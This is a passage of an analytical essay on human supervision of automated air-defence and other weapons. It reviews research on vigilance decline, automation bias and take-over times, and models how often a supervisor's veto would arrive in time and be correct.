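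Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that the experts had no significant vigilance decrement, but their data do not rule out a substantial one over a full session. For every five further women, the odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. At the lower end of that interval, compounded over 200 women, the experts would find about a fifth fewer cancers, a relative loss as large as in some of the early laboratory curves. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a small fall in cancers detected, about 5 per cent over the first 100 cases, although it could not count the cancers that radiologists had missed.

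Mammogram readers also have two advantages over radar operators. The image stays on the screen until they have finished, and they choose when to rest. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues offer these differences as reasons for their result and warn against assuming it holds for other tasks. A weapon supervisor has neither advantage, because the pace depends on the engagement.

The experts' threshold appears to have risen over time, so that they demanded more evidence before calling a woman back. They missed few additional cancers as a result, because they began with a low threshold, recalling more than four women for each one with cancer. A supervisor who trusts the weapon begins with a high threshold, and the same rise would make them miss a larger share of signals. Suppose two observers have the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2.68. The first raises false alarms on 4.7 per cent of non-signals and detects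 84 per cent of signals. The second raises false alarms on 0.1 per cent and detects 34 per cent. Both then raise their criterion, c, by 0.17, which lowers the first observer's false alarms to about 3.2 per cent. The first still detects 80 per cent of signals, but the second detects 28 per cent, about a sixth fewer than before.

Sharpe and colleagues are much more pessimistic about professional performance. They cite a scoping review that found deterioration within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. They add that the review's effect sizes often exceeded 0.70 in partial eta squared, and interpret this to mean that time on task explains most of the variation in performance. That interpretation is too strong because partial eta squared leaves out variation that the analysis assigns to other causes. When researchers test the same people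 repeatedly, those causes usually include stable differences between people, so a small but very consistent decline can produce a high value.

Soldiers on simulated sentry duty show much the same decline in vigilance as laboratory volunteers, according to See. The studies used serving soldiers and realistic rifle simulators, which addresses the objection that laboratory volunteers are untrained students. They are good evidence that soldiers' vigilance declines under laboratory conditions. But many of them copied the intervals between targets from Mackworth's clock test, so they are weaker evidence about a sentry who waits weeks for a target.

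Researchers have studied the supervision of automation less. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, recorded brain activity from ten professional air traffic controllers during a 45-minute scenario run mostly by software. The patterns that marked falling vigilance in student volunteers also marked it in the controllers. This supports a common mechanism, but brain recordings can't measure how many machine errors a controller would miss.

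### What motivation and expertise change

Professionals differ from students in pay, danger, training and selection, and none of the studies in the table varied pay or danger separately. Danger does not seem to be enough to prevent the decline in performance, since the wartime radar observers' detections fell even with a real enemy below them. Mackworth's invented danger zone also had no effect, although his volunteers were never in danger. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that experts who want to reduce illness may maintain their performance better than people who search because a superior told them to. Sharpe and colleagues accept that motivation has a real but modest effect, but argue that it cannot reliably overcome the limits of attention.

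Motivation may act mainly on the response criterion. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an argument that people adopt a stricter criterion over time because of motivation and effort rather than because their senses tire. If so, an army that reprimanded supervisors for every unnecessary stop could steepen the decline.

Thackray and Touchstone give the clearest comparison of experts with novices. Their 16 controllers, who averaged more than ten years' field experience, watched the displayed altitudes of 16 simulated aircraft for changes beyond set limits. There were 40 such changes in two hours, and each disappeared after a minute if nobody noticed it. Fourteen of the controllers missed none and the other two missed one each. Of 16 students who had done the task in an earlier study, only eight missed none, and five missed between two and four. The controllers were also faster throughout, but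 both groups slowed by a similar amount after 90 minutes.

On this evidence, expertise improved overall performance but did not change the decline. The groups were small, so a moderate difference in decline could have gone undetected. The controllers' task was also so easy that a decline could hardly have shown up in anything except speed. Thackray and Touchstone admit that the slowing was small in absolute terms. They were more worried that a controller who had slowed in this way would respond badly to an emergency, which they had not yet tested.

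Lifeguards are a second example. Sharpe and colleagues report that detection can begin to fall after five minutes of watching a pool, and that experience, working memory and the number of bathers affect the decline but do not eliminate it.

Practice can hide a decline in vigilance as well as prevent one. Rann and Almor asked 123 people in two experiments to respond to targets while following a moving object in a driving simulator. Over the combined task, which lasted about 12 minutes, performance changed in different ways depending on the measure and how quickly targets appeared, rather than following a single downward curve. They point out that people who are still learning a task may improve while their attention weakens, so their scores can stay level or even rise at first.

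A supervisor who answers the radio, keeps a log and checks equipment does work closer to this combined task than to watching a clock hand. Rann and Almor conclude that overload, boredom and a preference for more rewarding activities can all contribute to the decline. But 12 minutes is far too short to show what happens on a night shift, when the radio goes quiet and boredom may set in.

### Why real operations reveal so little

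A good safety record seems like the natural way to settle the matter. Suppose that a weapon makes n engagements without an error, and that each carries the same independent chance, p, of an error. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A weapon that has completed a hundred engagements without error could still have an error rate as high as about 3 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 error-free engagements under similar conditions, a number few air-defence crews will ever approach.

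Even this bound describes the weapon and crew together, and the supervisors' veto is tested only when the weapon begins a wrong engagement. If a force had recorded three wrong engagements and its supervisors had caught all of them, their true miss rate could still be as high as 63 per cent under the exact formula. Accident reports, by contrast, record failures but not how often the same people succeeded. In 2012, according to See, three protesters broke into a uranium storage site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and set off alarms, but more than two hours passed before anyone detected the breach. The case shows that trained guards can fail badly, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

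Measuring a decline within a watch takes far more data than measuring an overall error rate. If detection falls from 85 to 75 per cent during a watch, a researcher needs about 250 signals from the early part of watches and another 250 from the late part to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the decline at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If a real signal came once a month, collecting them would take more than 40 years.

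Researchers get around this by inserting artificial signals, as the NORAD and airport studies did, but that makes signals more common. In Buser's study, about one image in 45 contained a projected threat, and the screeners learned at once whether they had caught it. A weapon supervisor normally gets neither that practice nor that feedback. Inserting a fake wrong engagement into a live weapon could also lead the crew to halt a defence it needed. A simulator is safer, but the crew knows that nobody will die, so the original objection to laboratory studies applies again. Researchers still face such difficulties, and *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) gives practical guidance on running vigilance studies outside the laboratory.

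### When signals almost never come

Experiments may also make monitoring look safer than it is, because their signals are so frequent. The controllers in Thackray and Touchstone's task had one every three minutes on average. In the breast-screening study, about one woman in a hundred had cancer. Cain's slides on airport security in *Vigilance decrement* report that volunteers missed about 20 per cent of weapons when half of the bags contained one, and over 40 per cent when only one bag in 50 did.

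The formula for the best criterion suggests that the ideal observer who detected about 35 per cent of signals at a rate of one in a hundred would detect only about 2 per cent at one in 10,000. Real people may not adjust that far, and a commander would not treat misses and false alarms as equally serious, as this calculation does. Still, experiments with a signal every few minutes cannot show how someone behaves after a year without one.

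The rarity of signals could also make the decline within a watch look smaller. If people become reluctant to report signals as they learn how rare they are, a supervisor who has sat through hundreds of empty watches will already be reluctant when the next one begins. Detection may then be low from the first minute, with little room to fall. Stable detection in the field is therefore reassuring only if the detection rate is high, as it was for the controllers.

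How rare the signals are depends on which events the supervisor has to judge. Bad decisions may be very rare among thousands of ordinary tracks, but if the weapon reports each engagement, the supervisor only has to judge engagements, and a much larger share of those could be wrong.

### What to expect of a military supervisor

We can be confident that training and danger do not make anyone immune to lapses. Soldiers, controllers, ship's officers and wartime radar crews have all shown some decline, and the result does not depend on any one laboratory. There is moderate evidence that trained people start from a higher level than students, slow down before they miss much, and have more trouble on night shifts.

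The size of the decline in an on-the-loop weapon crew is unknown. None of these studies measured how often a supervisor on a real, quiet watch notices that an automated weapon has chosen the wrong target. Mackworth's half-hour limit and the estimate that detections fall by a tenth in the first 30 minutes come from different tasks and may not apply to weapon crews. There is even less evidence for assuming that crews stay alert because they are professionals. Fatigue may also be a smaller risk than supervisors rarely expecting the weapon to be wrong, and shorter watches would do little to change that expectation.

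## Why an alert supervisor may still accept a machine's error

People often use "poor vigilance" to describe three different failures that lead a supervisor to let a wrong engagement proceed. Suppose an air-defense battery's software labels a friendly jet as an incoming missile. One supervisor doesn't look at the screen in time. Another sees the warning and the label but never compares the label with the track's height, speed or route. A third makes the comparison, sees that the track is too slow for a missile, and decides that the computer must be right. None of them presses the stop key, so the outcome alone does not show which failure occurred.

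Psychologists have two terms for why an alert supervisor may accept a machine's error. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output over contrary evidence, or in place of looking for evidence. The terms overlap, since a supervisor who accepts an output without checking it may show both.

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, divide the errors that automation bias causes into two types. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. A supervisor who lets a weapon fire at a mislabelled jet takes no action, but the error is closer to commission because the supervisor accepted the machine's wrong answer.

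Letting the weapon fire may also feel safer than stopping it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. If supervisors judge themselves in the same way, they will blame themselves less for failing to stop a wrong shot than for doing equal harm by halting a correct one, so when in doubt they will lean towards letting the weapon fire.

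### Monitoring a machine that is usually right

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer, manage fuel and watch the engines in a simulated flight. Automation dealt with most engine faults, and the volunteers had to step in when it missed one. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the constant automation caught about 33 per cent of the faults it missed, while those with the variable automation caught 82 per cent. When watching the engines was their only job, volunteers caught nearly all of the missed faults.

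A weapon that makes one mistake in months is harder to supervise than automation that fails repeatedly in an afternoon. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would notice a single failure in a half-hour session. More people missed it when they had other tasks to do and when it came late in the session. But each volunteer had only one failure to catch or miss, so the study is better evidence that these effects exist than of their size.

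A review of this research by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Boredom draws a weapon supervisor's eyes from the screen during the empty hours, but complacent failures to check the weapon are more likely once a raid begins, when the radio, several tracks and new orders all need attention. A second task given to relieve boredom could therefore make the supervisor check the weapon less.

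Making the weapon more accurate may not help the crew catch its remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate weapon could still reduce the total number of wrong engagements, but the crew would probably stop a smaller share of its errors.

Checking a machine less is sometimes reasonable, because someone with three jobs should spend less time on the one that a machine does well. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they could, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Checking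 less is complacent only when the machine's record and the stakes justify checking more. When wrong engagements are rare, nobody has a long enough record to say exactly how much checking is enough.

Expertise does not seem to protect people from accepting a machine's errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also found automation bias in both groups, whether people worked alone or in teams, and training and instructions did not prevent it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly reports that the interfaces of Airbus and Boeing aircraft contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

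Some training does improve checking. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues let some trainees experience rare failures of an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. Those trainees later checked the aid's advice more than others did, although still not completely. Crews would probably check more if they saw the system fail in training than if they were only told that it could.

### Accepting advice after checking it

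Many experiments record that people accepted wrong advice, but not whether they checked it first. Cummings and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which a monitoring aid reduced errors when it worked properly. Participants made more errors when the aid missed an event or recommended the wrong action, even though they had reliable evidence that contradicted it. They may have ignored that evidence, or they may have read it and overruled it.

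Other researchers have separated these possibilities by recording which readings people opened before following an aid's wrong diagnosis. Some people skipped readings that would have exposed the error. Others opened all the necessary readings but followed the advice anyway, because they discounted the contrary evidence or looked at it without taking it in. A checklist could help people who skip readings but would do much less for someone who has already completed every check on it.

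A supervisor can also notice that something is wrong but be unable to work out what. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines flight to Cali, Colombia, accepted an unfamiliar approach and chose the first waypoint the flight computer listed. It was the wrong one, 132 miles away, and the aircraft began a wide turn to the east. The crew knew they should be flying straight, so they took manual control and turned back towards Cali. By then they were so far off course that they hit a mountain, and all but four people on board died.

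Cummings and colleagues blame the crash partly on automation bias, because the pilots kept relying on the computer after its guidance had become confusing. But the captain had chosen the waypoint, and the crew was behind schedule, so it is hard to say how much trust in the computer contributed. It is not clear that more alertness would have helped, since the pilots noticed the turn.

### Supervising Tomahawk missiles

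Mary Cummings studied automation bias in a task close to weapon supervision, using a simulator for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. One display showed all missiles and targets on a map, with a time bar for each missile's fuel and impact. Another helped the controller decide which missile to send to a new target.

In 2004 Cummings found evidence of automation bias when a decision aid recommended a single course of action for new targets. Her later chapter with Mitchell and Sheridan does not give the error rate, so the finding shows that automation bias can occur in a military task but not how often. The chapter also diagnoses automation bias in the Patriot crews of 2003, who did not veto the computer's choices.

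In a related experiment, Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain measured how many missiles a controller could supervise. Controllers had 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight, with 13 or 14 people at each level, and new targets arrived every two or four minutes. They planned and supervised but did not steer the missiles manually. At both rates, controllers with 16 missiles performed significantly worse and had poorer situation awareness than those with 8 or 12. This shows that a fully occupied supervisor can lose track of the situation, which they need to understand to check a label. The experiment does not show automation bias, because it measured overall performance rather than how many of the computer's errors people accepted.

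Designers can reduce that load by having the computer do more of the analysis, but this can hide information a supervisor needs to check the computer's work. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One listed the details and did little filtering, while the other showed a graphic and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices. In preliminary tests, military users found the detailed display too much work but felt that the graphic left out too much to understand the problem fully. When Cummings and Guerlain planned automation for the Tomahawk interface, they considered identifying where not to use automation as important as identifying where to use it.

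### Testing the public and military cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger test. They showed about 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants had ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and some or all of the aircraft's features hidden. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively trained or still in training.

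Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so it is not a rate of automation bias. It also understates how often people deferred to advice that contradicted them. If correct and incorrect suggestions were equally common, about half the advice contradicted the participant. If people also changed their answers only when contradicted, they deferred in about 46 per cent of disagreements.

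Deferring to the machine was often reasonable, because participants had little reason to trust their own judgment. In the five practice rounds, with no time limit and a clear view, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, barely better than guessing between two options.

People's likelihood of changing their answer in response to the AI also varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The predicted chance was 20 per cent for those with the least, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. A short familiarisation course could conceivably move a crew from the least knowledgeable group to the middle one, making its members more likely to change their answers, but the survey compared different people and did not train anyone.

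In May 2025, Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. These results cast doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument that the public was a fair substitute for the junior military personnel who would do such identification.

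The result is encouraging, and it goes against the view that military pressure for speed makes officers trust machines too much. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in warfighting and AI may explain it, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Only 45 per cent of the invited cadets volunteered, and all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The researchers also surveyed the public roughly two or more years before the cadets, and many people learned a good deal about AI in between.

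Even a perfect comparison between cadets and the public would be weak evidence of how often a weapon crew defers to the machine. Survey participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a crew sees the machine's label first and may never form an independent judgement. Participants who did nothing kept their own answer, but a supervisor on the loop who does nothing accepts the machine's. The survey's adviser also had no record of correct answers built up over months of use. These differences would probably make a crew more deferential than the survey suggests, although responsibility for real lives could have the opposite effect. A survey can suggest which people defer more, but estimating how often they would defer at a console requires a realistic simulator and a long run of correct engagements before the machine makes an error.

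### Harder cases and less practice

To overrule a machine, a supervisor needs good reason to think their own judgement is better. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to remove that reason. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify, often because they consider people unreliable. They leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also no longer does the routine work that would have maintained their skills. When the operator has to take over, something unusual has usually happened, so the situation demands more skill than ordinary operation.

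Bainbridge also argued that when a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person cannot follow each step as it happens. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, which requires a good sense of what a normal result looks like.

Air defence has developed in the way she described. According to Hawley and colleagues, crews in the era of anti-aircraft guns had a simple decision to make. They fired if a target threatened them or the area they defended. By the 1970s, a command system called Missile Minder could recommend which unit should engage which threat, and Patriot later put this kind of logic into the weapon itself. Hawley and colleagues say the two main problems when operators become supervisors are that they lose situation awareness and their skills decay. Compared with a crew that classifies tracks by hand every day, a crew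 that watches software do it gets much less practice at telling odd but harmless tracks from dangerous ones, and so has less reason to trust its own doubts.

Practice can restore some of this skill. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. Cummings and colleagues mention the option of turning the automation off for a set period every hour so that operators have to work manually. In live air defence this would slow the response to a real attack, so it would be safer to practise in a simulator. The simulations would have to include wrong labels that look plausible, because a crew that rehearses only correct engagements only practises agreeing with the machine.

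### Where rest and rotation help

Shorter watches, breaks and rotation keep supervisors more rested, so they are more likely to be looking when a launch warning appears. Rest may also help a little with checking the warning, since tired people take shortcuts. But it doesn't give supervisors evidence that the display leaves out, experience of the weapon being wrong, or the confidence to overrule it.

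Suppose, using invented rates, that a supervisor looks in time at 90 per cent of wrong engagements, checks half of those, and acts on the contrary evidence in 60 per cent of the cases checked. The supervisor would then try to stop 27 per cent of wrong engagements. If rest enabled the supervisor to look in time at all of them and changed nothing else, the figure would rise to 30 per cent. If training and a better display instead raised the share checked from 50 to 90 per cent, it would rise to about 49 per cent. A force could estimate its own rates only if its simulators recorded what supervisors looked at before they allowed a wrong engagement.

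## How much time a veto needs and how often it would be right

A supervisor who spots a wrong engagement and is willing to overrule the machine may still act too late, and one who acts in time may stop a correct shot. Timing depends on the speed of the target, the weapon and the person. How often a veto is right depends heavily on how often the weapon makes mistakes, and a very reliable weapon is the hardest to veto correctly.

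### The engagement window

The time available for a veto is roughly the time the target takes to arrive, less the time the weapon needs to deal with it:

engagement window ≈ (distance at first detection ÷ closing speed) − time the weapon needs to act

The weapon needs time to form a track, prepare a launcher and reach the target, which leaves less time for a veto. If the crew can abort an interceptor in flight, as on Patriot, they can still veto during part of its flight. A gun crew can cease fire but can't recall rounds already in the air.

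In early 2024, US destroyers in the Red Sea were defending ships against ballistic missiles that the Houthis, a militia in Yemen, launched from the shore. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, a transcript of a CBS television report, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper put the missiles' speed at about 3,000 miles an hour. Commander Justin Smith, captain of the USS Mason, said in the same report that he could see them one to two minutes out, which at that speed means 50 to 100 miles away. He had 9 to 15 seconds of that time to decide what to do, so everything else took at least 45 seconds.

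Smith was deciding whether to fire, so he was in the loop. A supervisor of an automatic system on the same ship would probably have about as long to stop a shot, plus any time after launch when the interceptor could still be aborted. Slower missiles leave more time only if the ship detects them early. In 2016 the Mason's combat system took about 90 seconds to detect, track and destroy a cruise missile, according to Stars and Stripes. In 2024 another destroyer had to use its last-resort gun on a cruise missile a mile away, which was six seconds from the ship if it was flying at 600 miles an hour.

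Patriot crews may have longer. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for an MIT course, gives rough figures of 20 seconds for sensors to report a launch, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify it and identify the target, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load the data. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile took three to four minutes to arrive. Even if the crew used its full minute, the shortest flight would leave 80 seconds for the interceptor to reach the missile.

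Mortar rounds leave the supervisor much less time. Ignoring air resistance, a round fired at 45 degrees stays in the air for √(2R ÷ g) seconds, where R is the horizontal distance it travels in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A round that lands 3 kilometres away flies for about 25 seconds. If the radar needs 5 seconds to form a track and the defending gun must open fire 8 seconds before impact, the supervisor has about 12 seconds to notice, for instance, that a friendly helicopter is in the line of fire.

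A supervisor's time to veto a strike starts when the display shows which target the loitering munition has selected, even if the munition has already been searching for half an hour. Suppose the munition dives from a kilometre away at 50 metres per second. If the display shows the target only when the dive begins, the supervisor has less than 20 seconds. Requiring the munition to mark its target and circle for two minutes before diving would give the supervisor up to 140 seconds.

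| Engagement | Time until impact | Time for human judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile against a ship | 60–120 s from detection | 9–15 s | Rev |
| Al Samoud missile against a Patriot site | 180–240 s from launch | 10–60 s | Bertuccelli |
| Mortar round from 3 km | 25 s from launch | About 12 s | Calculation with assumed radar and gun times |
| Loitering munition, target shown at the dive | 20 s from the dive | Under 20 s | Assumed distance and speed |
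| Loitering munition, target shown two minutes earlier | 140 s from marking | Up to 140 s | Assumed distance and speed |

A weapon that fires automatically as soon as it is ready will shorten these times. A slow target may not lengthen them, because software that has mistaken a friendly jet for a missile will fire as quickly as it would at a real missile, however slowly the jet is flying.

Some of the time gained by faster detection may be needed for checking. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) makes this argument about nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. AI might detect a launch sooner, but people would have to verify each detection because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Verification could take at least as much time as the AI had saved.

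### How long people take to step back in

We have to compare these windows with the time a person needs to look up, understand the situation, decide and press the key. Much of the evidence comes from automated cars, whose drivers must sometimes take over suddenly after doing very little.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from a warning or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average across 520 groups and conditions was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

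People seem to take longer partly because they are given more time. When researchers compared a generous time limit with a tight one in the same study, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer with the generous limit. Drivers were also a second faster the second time they had to take over. In a few studies, they responded about 1.4 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual warning, and about 1.2 seconds later if their eyes had been closed beforehand. An audible alarm and regular drills might therefore save a weapon crew a second or two, which matters when the captain of a destroyer has nine seconds.

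These averages hide the people who would respond too late. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that collisions come from the outliers and that the analysis measured how fast drivers took over, not how well. EE World describes an experiment in which drivers under no particular time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

A supervisor who has to decide whether a label is wrong must first understand the situation, whereas a driver can brake before understanding much about the traffic. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated motorway scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, with four or six other cars. After each scene, participants placed the cars on a map and marked each as faster or slower than their own. Their accuracy about the number and position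 of the cars stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their accuracy about speed was still improving at 20 seconds.

Speed helps distinguish a jet from a missile, and a weapon display can show it as a number, so a supervisor may not need 20 seconds to judge it. But the supervisor may still have to compare the track with flight plans and radio messages, which the motorway task did not require. Lu's participants were also watching from the first frame. In other research that Lu and colleagues cite, drivers who had not been controlling the car needed at least eight seconds' warning before they could spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as well as drivers who had been in control throughout could.

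The task in a study of simulated air traffic control was closer to supervising a machine that acts by itself. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students one of two kinds of software. One kind resolved conflicts, in which aircraft were on course to come too close, by moving the aircraft apart. The other only highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height and left the student to judge and act. Both kinds missed 6 of 30 conflicts over an hour and a half. Students caught a similar share of the missed conflicts with either kind, but those whose software normally acted for them took 12.1 seconds longer.

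The delay would use up most or all of the destroyer captain's 9 to 15 seconds. The captain's delay might be shorter, because a missile alarm would hurry people more than an unmarked conflict on a map. The students also had to notice that the software had failed to act, whereas a weapon supervisor has to notice that the weapon has acted wrongly. Still, the experiment suggests that people can keep catching errors at the same rate but become too slow to correct them. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a 2026 review, also lists slower responses when automation handles routine tasks as one way controllers' attention fails.

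### The chance of stopping a wrong shot

An alert supervisor needs roughly half a second to look at the display, 7 to 12 seconds to understand it, and a second or two to decide and press the key. The total is about 9 to 15 seconds, which happens to match the captain's decision time. A supervisor who needed all of that time would have none left for doubt, a second look or a question over the radio.

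The effect on a veto depends on how much these times vary. Suppose an alert supervisor takes a median of 12 seconds to decide, with about two thirds of decisions taking between 7 and 20 seconds and a long tail of slow ones (a lognormal distribution). Suppose a supervisor who has been watching passively takes twice as long, which adds about as much delay as Griffiths and colleagues found. We can then multiply the chance of deciding in time by the chances of the other three steps, which we assume are 90 per cent for noticing, 60 per cent for recognising the error, and 95 per cent for the stop taking effect.

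| Window | Alert supervisor decides in time | Successful veto | Passive supervisor decides in time | Successful veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 s | 28% | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| 15 s | 67% | 34% | 17% | 9% |
| 30 s | 97% | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 60 s | 99.9% | 51% | 97% | 50% |

The passive supervisor does almost as well as the alert one with a minute to veto, and both usually fail with nine seconds. Slow reactions after a long quiet watch matter most when the window is about 15 to 30 seconds, so measures that keep supervisors engaged are most valuable for weapons that allow that much time. Extending the window beyond a minute adds almost nothing on its own, because the supervisor in this example still fails to recognise four errors in ten.

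Multiplying these chances gives the right result only if each is measured on cases that passed the earlier steps. A simulator test in which supervisors are shown a mislabelled jet and asked whether the label is right measures recognition but not noticing. The chance of deciding in time must also be measured on realistic cases, including those in which the supervisor noticed late and had less time left to decide.

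### Several engagements at once

A supervisor who checks n engagements in turn within a shared window of W seconds has at most W ÷ n seconds for each. In a one-minute window, two engagements leave 30 seconds each and four leave 15. At the rates above, the chance that an alert supervisor stops any given wrong shot is 51 per cent with one engagement, 50 per cent with two and 34 per cent with four.

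CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, reported that two destroyers defeated three ballistic missiles, three drones and a cruise missile over 30 November and 1 December 2024. If all seven had arrived within one minute, a single supervisor would have had less than nine seconds for each and about a 13 per cent chance of stopping a wrong shot. Attacks are often more spread out. According to Task & Purpose, the USS Carney dealt with twelve drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, an average of one every 43 minutes. But attackers choose the spacing and have good reason to bunch missiles together.

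Being busy leaves people less time and also makes them miss more. Griffiths's students rated their workload from 1 to 10, and each point above a student's own average divided the odds of catching a missed conflict by 1.75. If that applied to a supervisor who normally caught 80 per cent of errors, a one-point rise would mean catching about 70 per cent.

Supervisors need not divide their time equally. They could let the system engage the obvious missiles and spend the minute on the one track that looks odd, provided the display helps them find it. A screen that marks every engagement with the same red symbol makes this much harder.

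### When most vetoes would be wrong

Suppose a very good supervisor has enough time to veto any shot, and stops 90 per cent of wrong shots and only 5 per cent of correct ones. If the weapon is wrong once in 1,000 engagements, 10,000 engagements include 10 wrong shots and 9,990 correct ones. The supervisor stops 9 of the wrong shots and about 500 of the correct ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the vetoes are right.

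In general, if e is the weapon's error rate, h is the share of wrong shots that the supervisor stops and f is the share of correct shots that the supervisor stops, then

P(shot was wrong, given a veto) = e·h ÷ [e·h + (1 − e)·f]

| Weapon's error rate | Share of vetoes that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 19 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% |

Requiring more evidence before stopping a shot would help only to a limited extent. A supervisor with the same sensitivity who stopped only one correct shot in 1,000 would catch about 43 per cent of the wrong ones and miss the rest. If one shot in 1,000 were wrong, about 30 per cent of that supervisor's vetoes would be right.

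Real error rates may be much higher than one in 1,000. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, an error rate of 18 per cent. If that rate was typical, four in five of the first supervisor's vetoes would have been right. But with only 11 engagements, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, so the share of correct vetoes could be anywhere from about 30 to 95 per cent.

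An average error rate is also a poor guide to whether a particular shot is a mistake. During a mass missile raid, nearly everything the weapon selects may be a real missile. A single track among friendly aircraft, with no other sign of an attack, is much more likely to be a mistake. A weapon might err once in 10,000 engagements during the raid and once in 10 when it engages lone tracks of this kind. The same supervisor's vetoes would then be right 0.2 per cent of the time during the raid and 67 per cent of the time for the lone tracks. Hawley thinks crews should learn from experience when they can trust the system and when to look harder. On these figures, practice should probably concentrate on lone tracks and crowded friendly airspace, where a doubt is most likely to be justified.

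### The cost of stopping a correct shot

If an operator wrongly vetoes an interception, the missile continues toward a ship or a city. Commander Smith said the Houthis "just have to get it right once". In January 2024, a drone strike on a base in Jordan killed three US service members, according to CBS News. A mistaken veto could have the same result, whatever the reason that drone got through.

Requiring a person's approval again can be dangerous for the same reason. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force let the batteries fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical, and that the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. The delay caused no harm because no more ballistic missiles came.

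Suppose that blocking a correct shot would cost B lives on average and allowing a wrong one would cost F. A supervisor who wants to minimise deaths should stop the shot only if the chance that it is wrong is greater than

B ÷ (B + F)

Bertuccelli weighed the possible loss of thousands of people if a crew failed to fire against the loss of fewer than ten if it shot down a friendly aircraft. If those losses are set at 1,000 and 10, the supervisor should be 99 per cent sure that a shot is a mistake before vetoing it. Those figures are close to the worst case for a missile, since many missiles fall on empty ground and another battery may have time to fire. If blocking a correct shot led to 10 deaths on average and the friendly jet carried two people, the threshold would be 83 per cent. If the target might instead be an airliner with 200 people on board, a 5 per cent chance of error would justify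 a veto.

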